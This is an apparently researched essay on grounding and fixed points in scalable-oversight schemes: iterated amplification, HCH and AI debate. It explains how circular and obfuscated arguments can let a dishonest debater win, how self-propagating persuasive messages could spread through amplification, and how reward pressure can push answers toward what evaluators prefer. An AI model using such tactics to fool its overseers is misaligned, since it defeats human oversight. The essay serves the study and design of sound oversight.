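The mathematician F. Robert proved a similar result for Boolean networks, which are sets of yes/no entries that a fixed rule recomputes from one another. *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network* (2020) states that if a network has no loops, meaning no chain of influence among its *n* entries leads back to its start, then it has exactly one fixed point, and every starting table reaches it within *n* steps. According to *Robert's theorem and graphs on complete lattices* (2023), this convergence to a single fixed point isn't limited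 to yes/no entries. Robert's theorem applies to networks with no loops, while the argument from rank allows loops elsewhere in the table as long as the question we care about doesn't depend on them.

It also doesn't matter much whether training updates all the answers together or one at a time. *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks* (2009) notes that Robert's convergence result holds when entries change one at a time. Similarly, if training works through the whole list of questions repeatedly, a question of rank *n* has its grounded answer after at most *n* complete passes. A single pass is enough if it takes the questions in order of rank.

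Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions have to include the subquestions as well as the questions people care about. If nobody trains the model on a lemma, its answer about the lemma remains a guess, and so does every answer that depends on it.

### Circular questions under the same rounds

The proof gives no guarantee about ungrounded questions, and what happens to them depends on the kind of loop. Here are six yes/no questions whose answers are updated together, starting from a set of guesses.

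| How the agent answers | Guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes without asking | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Repeats the answer to the question above | no | no | yes | yes |
| Repeats its own question's answer | no | no | no | no |
| Reverses its own question's answer | no | yes | no | yes |
| Manager: repeats the deputy | yes | no | yes | no |
| Deputy: repeats the manager | no | yes | no | yes |

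The answer to the self-repeating question stays at the initial guess forever, and would have done so even if that guess had been "yes". The answer to the liar question flips every round, with the manager and the deputy swapping verdicts.

If training updates the manager first and then the deputy, the manager copies the deputy's "no", the deputy copies it back, and both end up at "no". If the deputy goes first, both end up at "yes". The verdict on the bridge therefore depends on the order of the updates. With three agents in a ring, each copying the next, the answers never settle under some fixed update orders. *Boolean automata isolated cycles and tangential double-cycles dynamics* (Demongeot, Melliti and colleagues, 2022) surveys how much the behaviour of such loops changes with the way they are updated.

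Exact rounds must end in a cycle, however tangled the loops are, as Donald Hobson pointed out in an online discussion of HCH. Hobson imagines a giant lookup table that maps every message under 10 kilobytes to another such message. A human in a box, with unlimited access to one table, writes the entries of the next. There are only finitely many tables, so one eventually comes up again, and because each table determines the next, the same sequence then repeats. A fixed point is a cycle of length one. Hobson warned that reaching the cycle could take a very long time. The cycle itself can also be long. For example, ten questions arranged in copying loops of two, three and five can take 30 rounds to return to where they started.

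Philosophers have studied this procedure for sentences. In the revision theory of truth, which Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta devised independently, we start by calling every sentence either true or false, then revise all the verdicts together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) has an example that carries over to delegates. Ann says yes if Bob or Carol says yes, Bob repeats Ann, and Carol says the opposite of Ann. From any of the eight possible sets of guesses, Ann and Bob settle on yes and Carol on no by the third round. Yet all three questions are ungrounded on most three-valued accounts, because each delegate needs someone else's answer first. So the converse of the convergence result is false, since an answer that comes out the same from every start may still be ungrounded.

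Training can also fail to find the only consistent answer. This happens with the pair on which supervaluation failed earlier. Dan repeats Eve, and Eve says yes if Dan's last answer was yes or her own was no. The only consistent outcome is for both to say yes. But if we update them together from any other start, they end up giving opposite answers and swapping them at every step. If we instead update them in turn, in either order, both reach "yes".

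If two separate training runs both settle but disagree on yes/no questions, a theorem in *Fixed points and connections between positive and negative cycles in Boolean networks* (2015) narrows down the cause. If a network has two different fixed points, it contains a loop with an even number of reversals (possibly none) along which the two differ at every entry. So if two perfect imitators of the same Hugh disagree about anything, they must disagree on every question in at least one such loop. That loop would be a good place to inspect, though the theorem doesn't show which run is right.

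Real training is more gradual than this. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability *p*, and each step moves *p* a tenth of the way towards the answer it should imitate. For the liar question the target is 1 − *p*, so a model that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.82, then 0.756, and eventually says "yes" about half the time instead of flipping between answers. For the self-repeating question the target is *p* itself, so *p* doesn't change. A manager at 0.9 and a deputy at 0.1 both drift to 0.5. Christiano and colleagues smoothed training further by having the decomposition procedure consult an average of recent versions of the model, over about 1,000 batches, and their early experiments suggested that this helped stability. Smoothing can stop answers from swinging, but it adds no evidence about the bridge.

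### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues ran four processes at once. The first sampled questions and used a hard-coded decomposition procedure, in place of a human, to answer each with the model's help. The second trained a separate network to predict the procedure's choices. The third used that network in place of the procedure to produce many more answers, and the fourth trained the model on those answers. Using the separate network meant that the method needed little expert time. Training required between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the real procedure per task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples.

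Each task came with some *primitive* questions about the puzzle, such as whether two points are adjacent. The procedure immediately received the correct answers to these, which is how it got its facts about the puzzle.

| Task | How a question breaks up | Does the chain end? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a reshuffling of 64 items *k* times | Apply it half as many times, twice, with one more application if *k* is odd | Yes, at single applications |
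| Evaluate a variable in a list of definitions | Evaluate the two variables in its definition | Yes, at variables defined as plain numbers |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | Yes, at patterns with no blanks |
| Find the distance between two points in a graph | Find the first step of the route, then the distance from there | Not always: the first-step question asks itself |
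| Find the label of a point's group | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | Unclear: the paper omits the full decomposition |

In the reshuffling task, questions that ask for two or three applications have rank 1, because the procedure can answer them without the model. Questions with four to seven applications have rank 2, and those with 32 to 63 have rank 5. Five exact rounds would therefore be enough, whatever the starting guesses. The pattern task needs at most six rounds, one for each blank. In the list of definitions, every variable depends only on earlier ones, so no loop can form either.

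The model learned the distance task even though the procedure for it is circular. To find the first step from *x* to *y*, the procedure begins by asking the model for the first step from *x* to *y*. A program that waited for each reply would never finish. Run this way, the procedure leaves that question ungrounded, along with the distance between any two points that aren't adjacent.

It could do so because the procedure compares the reply with a rival, which half the time is a random neighbour of *x*. It checks in the graph that both candidates are adjacent to *x*, and if they are, it asks how far each is from *y* and keeps the closer one. Suppose *y* is two steps from *x*. Sooner or later the rival is a neighbour of *x* that is also adjacent to *y*. The graph confirms that its distance is 1, while every neighbour that isn't adjacent to *y* gets a distance of at least 2. The good candidate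 is therefore kept, and later rivals can at best tie with it. Once the distances of 2 are right, the same comparison corrects the distances of 3, and so on. (The paper doesn't give this argument, but it follows from the decomposition.) A self-repeating question has no comparable check against the graph.

The procedure could also return a special "?" when the replies it got were inconsistent or inconclusive. Because "?" counts as an ordinary answer, a self-repeating question that started at "?" would stay there.

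The model learned all five tasks. It was at worst modestly slower to learn than with supervised learning on correct answers, and it used roughly twice the computation per question. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the goal was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it. These results are some evidence that training on grounded questions behaves roughly as the proof predicts, at least when a program splits up the questions.

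Later researchers have mostly studied related methods, in which something outside the loop checks the answers. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyse models that train on their own rewarded outputs. They prove that, under certain conditions on the starting model, task difficulty and the amount of data, moving from easy tasks to hard ones gives better guarantees than a fixed mixture. This resembles learning rank by rank, but the reward takes the place of Hugh's judgement in amplification. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), an exact interpreter for a small programming language checked every training example. The model improved each round but never matched what the original model could achieve with many attempts at each problem.

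### Errors and resemblances

The proof assumes perfect imitation, but small errors add up quickly. A pattern with six blanks depends on two patterns with five, four with four, and so on down to 32 with one, for 63 answers in all. If each is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁶³, or about 47 percent. Each round of training expands only one level of this tree, but the errors still accumulate. The model learns the one-blank patterns slightly wrong, uses two of them for each two-blank pattern, and then learns the result slightly wrong as well. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in the reshuffling task, where the model's assisted answers at each depth were a little less accurate than its own answers one level down.

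Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, which reviews schemes built from many short pieces of human work, concludes that reliability has to grow along with capability. The standard method in fault-tolerant computing is to compute each answer three times and take the majority. If errors were independent, this would cut a 1 percent error rate to 0.03 percent, and the chance of an error somewhere in the tree to about 1.9 percent. But copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Voting doesn't help with a self-repeating question, because all three copies repeat the same guess.

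Imitation can also remove errors. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* follows up the 2018 experiments with a small study of what happens when the overseer sometimes fails. The trained model became more reliable than the overseer it was imitating, probably because a network trained on mostly correct answers with scattered mistakes learns the most common answer. The report acknowledges that its author's mistakes spoiled many of its other results, so it shows only that the effect can happen. The network would still learn any mistakes that Hugh makes consistently.

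Oversight is more likely to fail when each overseer is much weaker than the system it supervises. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight in several levels. In its numerical examples, oversight of a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer succeeds less than 52 percent of the time, even with the best number of levels. (In chess, a 400-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91 percent.) Such failures affect grounded questions as much as ungrounded ones.

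A more basic difference from the theory is that a network doesn't store its answers as separate entries. Training it on one question changes its answers to similar ones. Suppose inspectors have answered "yes" for a hundred steel bridges, and the manager and the deputy keep passing the question about the hundred-and-first back and forth. The network will probably say "yes" to that one too, whatever its initial guess was. This may well be a sensible estimate, and it's better than a random guess that never changes. But it rests on the resemblance between the bridges, so the network would be just as confident if the last bridge had a crack. Pretraining has a similar effect, because the answer to an ungrounded question can follow whatever the internet text suggests.

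Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a self-repeating question in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, gushing tone they call "bliss", then trained each new model on the previous one's outputs. With 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in some runs the trait lasted at least 20 cycles. With less data, traits often faded. Each cycle restarted from the original model, so anything the examples did not carry over was lost.

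Traits rarely grew stronger, and small changes in the setup could stop them from doing so. In one setup, superstitious optimism grew with 24 starting examples but collapsed with 26. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of chat replies, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Roe and colleagues used small datasets, two families of models and 12 test questions per trait, and they studied traits rather than answers to questions. Still, we would expect this pattern if imitation preserves a guess imperfectly and resemblance to the original model pulls it back.

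### Answers that persuade their readers

In the loops so far, agents copied an answer because their rule required it. cousin_it's "universal answer", raised under paulfchristiano's post, instead spreads by brainwashing whoever reads it into passing it on. Nothing stops the spread in a scheme where every agent always consults another. If 1 percent of the entries in the initial table contain such a message, and every agent consults the answers to two questions chosen at random, about 2 percent of entries contain it after one round, 4 percent after two, and 92 percent after eight.

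Hugh doesn't need to be able to resist a brainwashing message, as long as the chain below him ends in people who answer without consulting anyone and so never see it. The convergence proof applies to the message as it does to any other wrong guess, so by the *n*th round the message has disappeared from the answers to all questions of rank *n* or less. The proof doesn't cover a message that some Hugh comes up with unaided, or one that an imperfect network produces by mistake in a later round.

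Charlie Steiner, replying to Hobson, was interested less in exact fixed points than in properties that spread from the answers a person reads to the answer that person writes. Steiner calls a small set of outputs an attractor if a person who receives one of them responds with another from the set. Very sad text might be an attractor if reading it reliably makes people write sadly, even if the wording changes at every step. For Steiner, lasting attractors are also self-repairing, meaning that a slightly altered input leads to a less altered output. A pattern of flashing lights that hypnotises its viewer would be a poor attractor, since a small copying error would stop it from working. More durable attractors would probably look like exaggerated forms of ordinary human nature.

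Attractors of this sort can affect grounded answers, because they don't need a loop. Questions pass down the tree and answers pass up, and a sad question can lead to sadder subquestions until, at the bottom, somebody answers sadly without consulting anyone. The whole tree finishes, and every answer has a rank. Steiner also considers attractors that hold only with high probability. If each level has a 95 percent chance of keeping a property, and nothing restores it once it is lost, it has a 60 percent chance of surviving ten levels and an 8 percent chance of surviving fifty. In HCH something may well restore it, because the same person sits at every level, with the same moods and blind spots. Starting the training from different guesses wouldn't help, since the property comes from Hugh, not the guesses.

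### When approval picks the answer

The discussion so far has assumed that the model learns by imitation. Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would instead learn a reward from the human's assisted judgement and train the model to maximise that reward. In a post, paulfchristiano describes an idealised version, max-HCH, in which a learner maximises the rating of a human who can consult the same system. He guesses that max-HCH could probably be as capable as the learner inside it, while the imitation version probably couldn't, which is a reason to want max-HCH.

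Under imitation, the answer to a self-repeating question stays at the initial guess, because nothing favours one answer over another. A reward can favour one. Suppose evaluators slightly prefer to hear that bridges are safe, and each round of training raises the odds of "safe" against "unsafe" by 10 percent. From even odds, fifty rounds bring them to about 117 to 1. The answer then depends little on the initial guess or on whether the bridge is safe, because training has selected the answer evaluators prefer from all those that could sustain themselves. The universal answer is also a bigger concern under reward. An imitator would find it only by chance, whereas a search for high ratings favours any message that makes its reader give one.

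Roe and colleagues observed this kind of push in a second set of experiments, which used direct preference optimization to train a model to favour chosen responses over rejected ones. The chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Traits reliably grew when each cycle continued from the previous model, in some runs to an extreme, and the text often stayed fairly coherent. This growth mostly vanished when each cycle restarted from the original model. The preference was artificial, since it always favoured the newer model's outputs, but Roe and colleagues think users who consistently like agreeable answers could exert a similar pressure.

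Training can also follow a reward that nobody designed. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) found that planning improved a great deal over repeated rounds of fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs, curated to keep only plans that solved the task. After a public release, users curate the outputs by choosing which ones to share, and the paper warns that this creates an implicit reward that can be difficult to control.

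The convergence proof extends to max-HCH only where the evaluator can rate every candidate answer using replies that are already settled. An evaluator who inspects the bridge before rating the answers meets this condition, and "safe" will lose its rating advantage if the bridge is cracked. The condition fails if the evaluator instead asks the machine whether the bridge is safe and gives the higher rating to whichever answer matches the reply, because this only rewards the machine for agreeing with itself.

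## When can a circular argument win a debate?

An imitator can keep repeating a self-justifying answer because nobody objects to it. Debate rewards a rival for objecting, but whether the objection succeeds depends on the rules, especially the rule for who wins an argument that never ends.

Suppose a free road joins two inland towns, A and B. The only road to the coast leaves from A and costs 5. Alice claims that A has a free route to the coast. When Bob asks why, she says that the road from A to B is free and that B has a free route to the coast. When Bob asks why B has one, she says that the road from B to A is free and that A has a free route to the coast.

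Both steps are valid because the road between the towns is free, so if either town had a free route to the coast, the other would have one too. A judge who checked one step against a map would find no error, even though getting to the coast from either town costs at least 5.

Alice uses the rule that a town has a free route if a free road leads from it to the coast, or to another town that has a free route. On this map, A's entry in the answer table copies B's and B's copies A's, as with the manager and the deputy. The entries are consistent whether both are "yes" or both are "no".

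Kripke's construction would leave both entries blank. But a route is a finite list of roads, so if we work outwards from the coast along free roads and never reach a town, that town has no free route and its blank can become a "no". Fixed-point logic, the study of rules that define things in terms of themselves, usually allows only "yes" and "no" in this way. Here the least fixed point is the consistent table with the fewest yeses (none), and the greatest fixed point is the one with the most (both towns). Alice's claim fails in the least and holds in the greatest. If no rule reverses a reply, the two tables differ only on questions that are ungrounded under the strong Kleene rules. They differ on A and B, but would match on a town with a free road straight to the coast.

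Asking for the cheapest price makes the problem worse. A's price is 5 or B's price, whichever is lower, and B's price equals A's. Any shared price from 0 to 5 satisfies both conditions, so 3 is as consistent as the true answer, 5. If the road between the towns cost even 1, only the true prices of 5 from A and 6 from B would fit, because each trip round the loop would add to the price.

### Who wins if the argument never ends?

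*Solving First-Order Fixed-Point Logics* (Kura and Unno, 2026) describes a version of a game logicians use for claims of this kind, in which a Verifier defends a claim against a Falsifier. With Alice as the Verifier and Bob as the Falsifier, Alice names a set of further claims that would make her claim true. Bob picks one of them, and Alice has to defend that one next. If a claim needs no support, Alice names the empty set and wins because Bob has nothing to pick. If no set of claims would be enough, Alice loses.

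If play goes on forever, Alice loses when the rules are meant to define a least fixed point and wins when they are meant to define a greatest fixed point. With this convention, Alice has a winning strategy for a claim exactly when the claim holds in the intended fixed point. Kura and Unno take this theorem from earlier work. *Least and greatest fixpoints in game semantics* (2010) likewise uses the same playing field for both kinds of fixed point and changes only who loses an infinite play.

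In the free-route game, Alice has to name B's free route to support A's, Bob has to pick it, and Alice then has to name A's again. Every move is forced, so the convention alone decides the winner.

An honest Alice can still win under a rule that she loses endless play. *Games for Topological Fixpoint Logic* (2016) explains why. Every claim in the least fixed point first enters it at some stage, and Alice can always defend it with claims that entered earlier. The stages can't go down forever, so Bob eventually runs out of moves. The game may still contain loops, but Alice can't win by going round them, because her winning plays have to reach a basic true fact in a finite number of steps, as *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic* (2019) points out.

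For other questions, Alice should win if play never ends. Suppose we ask whether a traveller starting at A could keep driving forever without paying. Alice says yes, because the road to B is free and the traveller could keep driving from there. Asked about B, she says the same of the road back to A. This argument is circular, like the earlier bad argument, but its conclusion is true because the traveller can drive back and forth forever. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) associates least fixed points with games about reaching a goal and greatest fixed points with "safety" games, where a player tries to avoid bad positions indefinitely. For questions that mix the two, Kura and Unno number the rules, and the lowest-numbered rule that comes up infinitely often decides who wins.

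We also can't simply penalise whoever argues in a circle, because Bob may have to do it too. If Bob has to defend the claim that A has no free route, he will say that the coast road has a toll and that B has no free route either, because B's only road leads to A, which has none. His argument is as circular as Alice's, but his conclusion is true. In Kura and Unno's treatment, negating a claim turns a least fixed point into a greatest one, which is why endless play should count in Bob's favour. In AI debate either debater may take either side, so the judge needs to know in advance which answer an unfinished argument favours, regardless of who defends it.

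### When time runs out

Real debates end, and Irving and colleagues limit the number of statements. At the limit, the judge has to decide what to do with a claim that no one has examined. Suppose Alice and Bob debate for ten rounds. Alice wins if the judge accepts the last claim because nobody has refuted it, and Bob wins if the judge rejects it because nobody has established it. The judge's default therefore determines the winner, as the rule about endless play would in a debate without a limit.

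Rejecting unexamined claims by default gives the same verdicts as starting with "no" for every town and applying the rule ten times. Accepting them is equivalent to starting with "yes" instead. Both defaults make mistakes on long but finite arguments. A judge who rejects unexamined claims will reject a true claim about a town twelve free roads from the coast. A judge who accepts them will accept a false claim about a town whose only way out is a twelve-road, one-way track to a closed quarry. A longer debate would correct both mistakes, but a judge who accepts unexamined claims will get A and B wrong however long the debate runs.

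The judge could also decline to give a verdict. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In their example, Alice says that a board game will take more than 100 moves to resolve, and then plays to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the game can be decided; otherwise, Alice has made her case. A debater could safely make the same claim about a free route from A, because the argument would only go in circles. Declining to give a verdict would be honest, but the map supports a stronger answer.

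One proposed check is to ask the judge's opinion at different points in the debate, because a debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge near the end. The check doesn't help with a circular argument. If Alice has persuaded the judge by the second statement, the judge hears nothing new in the next hundred and their opinion stays steady.

### Bob's winning move

Bob should point out that every free road from A or B leads back to A or B. This one statement covers Alice's whole argument, however long she could have kept it going. He does badly if he only asks "why?" after each of her claims.

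Bob has found what logic programming calls an *unfounded set*, a set of claims in which no member has support from outside the set. *Efficient Computation of the Well-Founded Semantics over Big Data* (2014) quotes the standard definition by Van Gelder and colleagues. Under this definition, every rule that could establish a claim in the set must rely either on something already known to be false or on another claim in the set. The condition that blocks a rule is called its "witness of unusability".

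Bob needs three witnesses for A and B:

| Way to get a free route | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| From A straight to the coast | The road costs 5 |
| From A through B | It needs B's free route, which is in the set |
| From B through A | It needs A's free route, which is in the set |

We can prove that such a set never contains a well-supported claim. Suppose some of its claims were established, and consider the first one. The rule that established it can't have relied on anything false. It can't have relied on another member of the set either, because none had been established yet. But by definition, every rule for a claim in the set relies on one or the other, so none of the claims can be established.

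Bob can also always make this move in principle, using the set of all claims that fail in the least fixed point. Any rule for one of these claims must rely on something false or on another claim that fails, or else the claim would have succeeded. The set is therefore unfounded. It is the greatest unfounded set, which *SLT-Resolution for the Well-Founded Semantics* defines as the union of all unfounded sets.

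The set might be very large, but the judge doesn't have to inspect all of it. If Bob says that no free road leaves an island of 3,000 towns, Alice only has to name one that does, and the judge can check that road. This reduces an argument that could have gone on forever to two statements. But Bob has to find a short description of the set, such as "the towns on the island". He could lose if the set exists but has no short description.

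An unfounded set always defeats the argument for a claim, but it doesn't always show that the claim is false. It does for routes, because the map shows every road. When the manager and the deputy both say the bridge is safe, they also form an unfounded set, but this shows only that they have given no reason to believe them. The same objection would apply if they both said "unsafe". Well-founded semantics, the theory in which unfounded sets originated, treats unsupported claims as false. According to *Query Answering in Resource-Based Answer Set Semantics* (2016), claims that occur only in positive loops come out false, while those in loops through negation are undefined. *Abduction in Well-Founded Semantics and Generalized Stable Models* gives the example "p if q, q if p", which has the same shape as Alice's argument, and both p and q are unfounded. This treatment suits databases and road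 maps, where a missing entry means "no". Applying it to bridges would be reckless if it meant taking a missing report of damage as proof that there was none.

### How much must the judge see?

The flaw in Alice's argument lies in the whole rather than in any one step, so a judge who sees one step at a time will miss it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at once. In their theory this judge can still be powerful, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score, though they suspect real people would do worse.

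If there were only two towns, a judge who sees three statements at a time would catch Alice, because A comes up again in the third. If the free roads made a ring of four towns, A would come up again only in the fifth statement, and the judge would never see the same town twice among the three. The judge needs the whole transcript or a summary that keeps the right information, such as a list of the towns so far or a number that must fall at every step.

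Even the whole transcript may not contain any repetition. Kura and Unno give the example of a program that keeps subtracting 1 from a number until it reaches 0. The program stops if it starts from 100, but it never stops if it starts from −1. Alice can still claim that it stops from −1 because it stops from −2, that it stops from −2 because it stops from −3, and so on, without ever making the same claim twice. Bob's move works here too. The negative numbers form an unfounded set, because subtracting 1 from a negative number always gives another negative number.

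In ordinary language, Alice can also repeat herself in different words. A program that only compares text would treat "A has a free route" and "you can get from A to the sea without paying" as different claims. Questioning separate copies of Alice doesn't help much either. It catches liars who contradict themselves, but here one copy would say that A has a free route, the other would say that B has one, and their answers would be consistent.

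### Arguments that attack each other

Objections can form loops as well. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory of argumentation that ignores the content of arguments and considers only which ones attack which. If two witnesses, Pat and Quinn, each testify that the other is lying, their testimonies attack each other.

In Dung's theory, a set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. To find the *grounded extension*, we start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add the ones these defend, and repeat until there is nothing new to add. The result is another least fixed point. Here each testimony has an attacker, so we have no arguments to start with and the grounded extension is empty.

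A *preferred extension* is a set of arguments that contains no attacks between its members, defends all of them, and can't grow without losing one of these properties. This example has two preferred extensions, one containing only Pat's testimony and the other only Quinn's. Each testimony defends itself because the two attack each other. As with the manager and the deputy, there are two consistent positions and no reason to choose one over the other.

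Undisputed video footage that refuted Quinn would settle the dispute. The footage would enter the grounded extension at the first stage and Pat's testimony at the second, and only one preferred extension would remain. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) numbers grounded arguments by stage, and the stage number corresponds to the rank of a question.

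Researchers have designed dialogue games to match Dung's extensions, which are fixed sets of arguments. In these games, a proponent puts forward an argument, the opponent attacks it, and they take turns attacking each other's last move until one of them has no legal move and loses. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (2019) takes the view that a game's rules and winning criteria together determine what the players' arguments establish. The rules about repetition matter most for loops.

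*A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* adapts a game by Prakken and Sartor in which the proponent may not repeat a move but the opponent may. Suppose the proponent puts forward Pat's testimony and the opponent replies with Quinn's. The proponent's only answer is to repeat Pat's testimony, which isn't allowed, so the proponent loses. This matches the grounded extension, which is empty. If instead only the proponent may repeat moves, the proponent can answer with Pat's testimony again, the opponent has no reply left, and the proponent wins. This matches the preferred extension that contains Pat's testimony. The repetition rule therefore determines who wins a loop, as the convention for endless play does.

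A rule against repeating arguments can give the win to the wrong player, even when it restricts both players. *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures* (2018) observes that most two-party protocols adopt some kind of non-repetition rule to ensure that dialogues end. In a game from *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation* (2023), no argument may appear twice. Suppose that, of three witnesses, Pat accuses Quinn, Quinn accuses Rae, and Rae accuses Pat. The proponent puts forward Pat's testimony, the opponent replies with Rae's, and the proponent replies with Quinn's. The opponent needs Pat's testimony to attack Quinn's, but the proponent has already used it. If a player without a move loses, the proponent wins with Pat's testimony, even though it belongs to neither the grounded extension nor the only preferred extension, both of which are empty.

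The adapted Prakken and Sartor game also requires the proponent's arguments to be minimal, so the proponent cannot disguise a repeated argument by adding irrelevant rules to it. This is easy to check when the arguments are formal, but for arguments in English the judge would have to recognise padding and paraphrase.

### AI protocols that assume an end

Formal work on AI debate has mostly avoided circular arguments by considering only questions whose chains of subclaims end. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate between debaters with unlimited computing power, judged by a fast algorithm, can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The number of statements in the debate may grow only polynomially with the length of the question, and the judge decides after the last one.

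In an example about counting primes, Alice says how many there are below about a billion and how many lie in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and Alice has to split it again. After about 30 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. The argument can't return to an earlier claim, because each range is half the size of the last.

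That proof lets the honest debater do any amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) aims to reduce this to a realistic amount. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the computation. In the paper's example, an AI reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and human raters might have to decide only whether one of the studies has a clear flaw.

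The argument can't be circular, because the computation must finish within a stated number of steps and each step can use only what the machine has already written. The guarantee also depends on the judge being right about the disputed step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if human judgement is wrong on some questions. Their protocol has a practical drawback too, since Alice must write out the entire argument. Recursive debate is attractive because it avoids this, but it has a different weakness.

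### Finite arguments that nobody can check

An *obfuscated argument* is a finite argument containing a false claim that neither debater can find. Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with debate.

In the standard example, a 600-digit number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the possible factors, up to the square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find out which in a reasonable time. Bob has to guess, Alice divides the range he chose into ten again, and after about 300 rounds they reach a single number. Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

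This case is almost the opposite of the free-route argument, where Bob can refute Alice in one sentence even though no chain of questions leads to a false basic fact. Here, the question of whether the number is prime is grounded and there is a false basic fact, but Bob can't find it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes Bob's job so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for their answers. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She is rewarded only if she gets the direction right, and the reward grows with Bob's error. In most rounds, the protocol measures that error by comparing Bob's earlier probability with the one his new estimates imply. In the last round, it compares his probability with human judgement.

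In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each a 10 percent chance. Alice doesn't know which range it is either, so she will most likely pick one without a factor, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. After another division, he gives each smaller range a 1 percent chance and is probably off by 0.01. Alice therefore has little to gain from hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

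This makes it harder for honest provers to defend true claims. Suppose a true claim depends on ten subclaims that must all be true. Bob could give each a 90 percent chance and choose his joint probabilities so that at least one subclaim is always false. His probabilities would then give the main claim no chance of being true, even though each estimate is only 0.1 too low. The protocol therefore requires *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if shifting the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. In the example, ρ is 10.

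Other arguments are much more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority changes only when about a quarter of those positive findings are wrong, so ρ is about 4. The first version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

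An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win, but Bob can defeat false arguments whether or not they are stable. Instability therefore causes the protocol to reject some truths but not to accept falsehoods. Bob's protection against false arguments holds on average over questions, and it may require a large strategy. The bound on the strategy's size includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about 1.07 billion for ten subclaims.

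As in the earlier protocols, the argument cannot be circular, because the decomposition has a fixed depth and human judgement settles the claims at the bottom.

### Catching a lie with probability 1 in 1,024

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in those answers, and if he is right, Alice loses. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After *d* levels, a human judge settles the claim they have reached.

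The protocol measures sensitivity by *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. A group of subclaims is critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every critical group has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all the weights, which is ρ, is as small as possible.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says all 99 do. At least 50 of her answers would have to be wrong to change the result, so Bob can give each paper a weight of 1/50. The weights add up to 99/50, or just under 2. If Alice says 66 papers support the claim, 17 mistakes are enough to change the result, and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she says 50 do, one mistake is enough, and the sum is 50.

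Bob can find a wrong answer without knowing in advance which of Alice's answers are wrong. If her conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a critical group, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. The group's weight is at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so if Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, he picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same bound applies at each level, so the chance that he follows false claims through all *d* levels is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With a sensitivity of ρ = 2 and a depth of *d* = 10, this is 1 in 1,024.

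| Alice's argument at each step | Sensitivity (rounded) | 5 levels | 10 levels | 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, all said to be true | 2 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1 million |
| Majority of 99, 66 said to be true | 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| Ten subclaims that must all be true | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10²⁰ |

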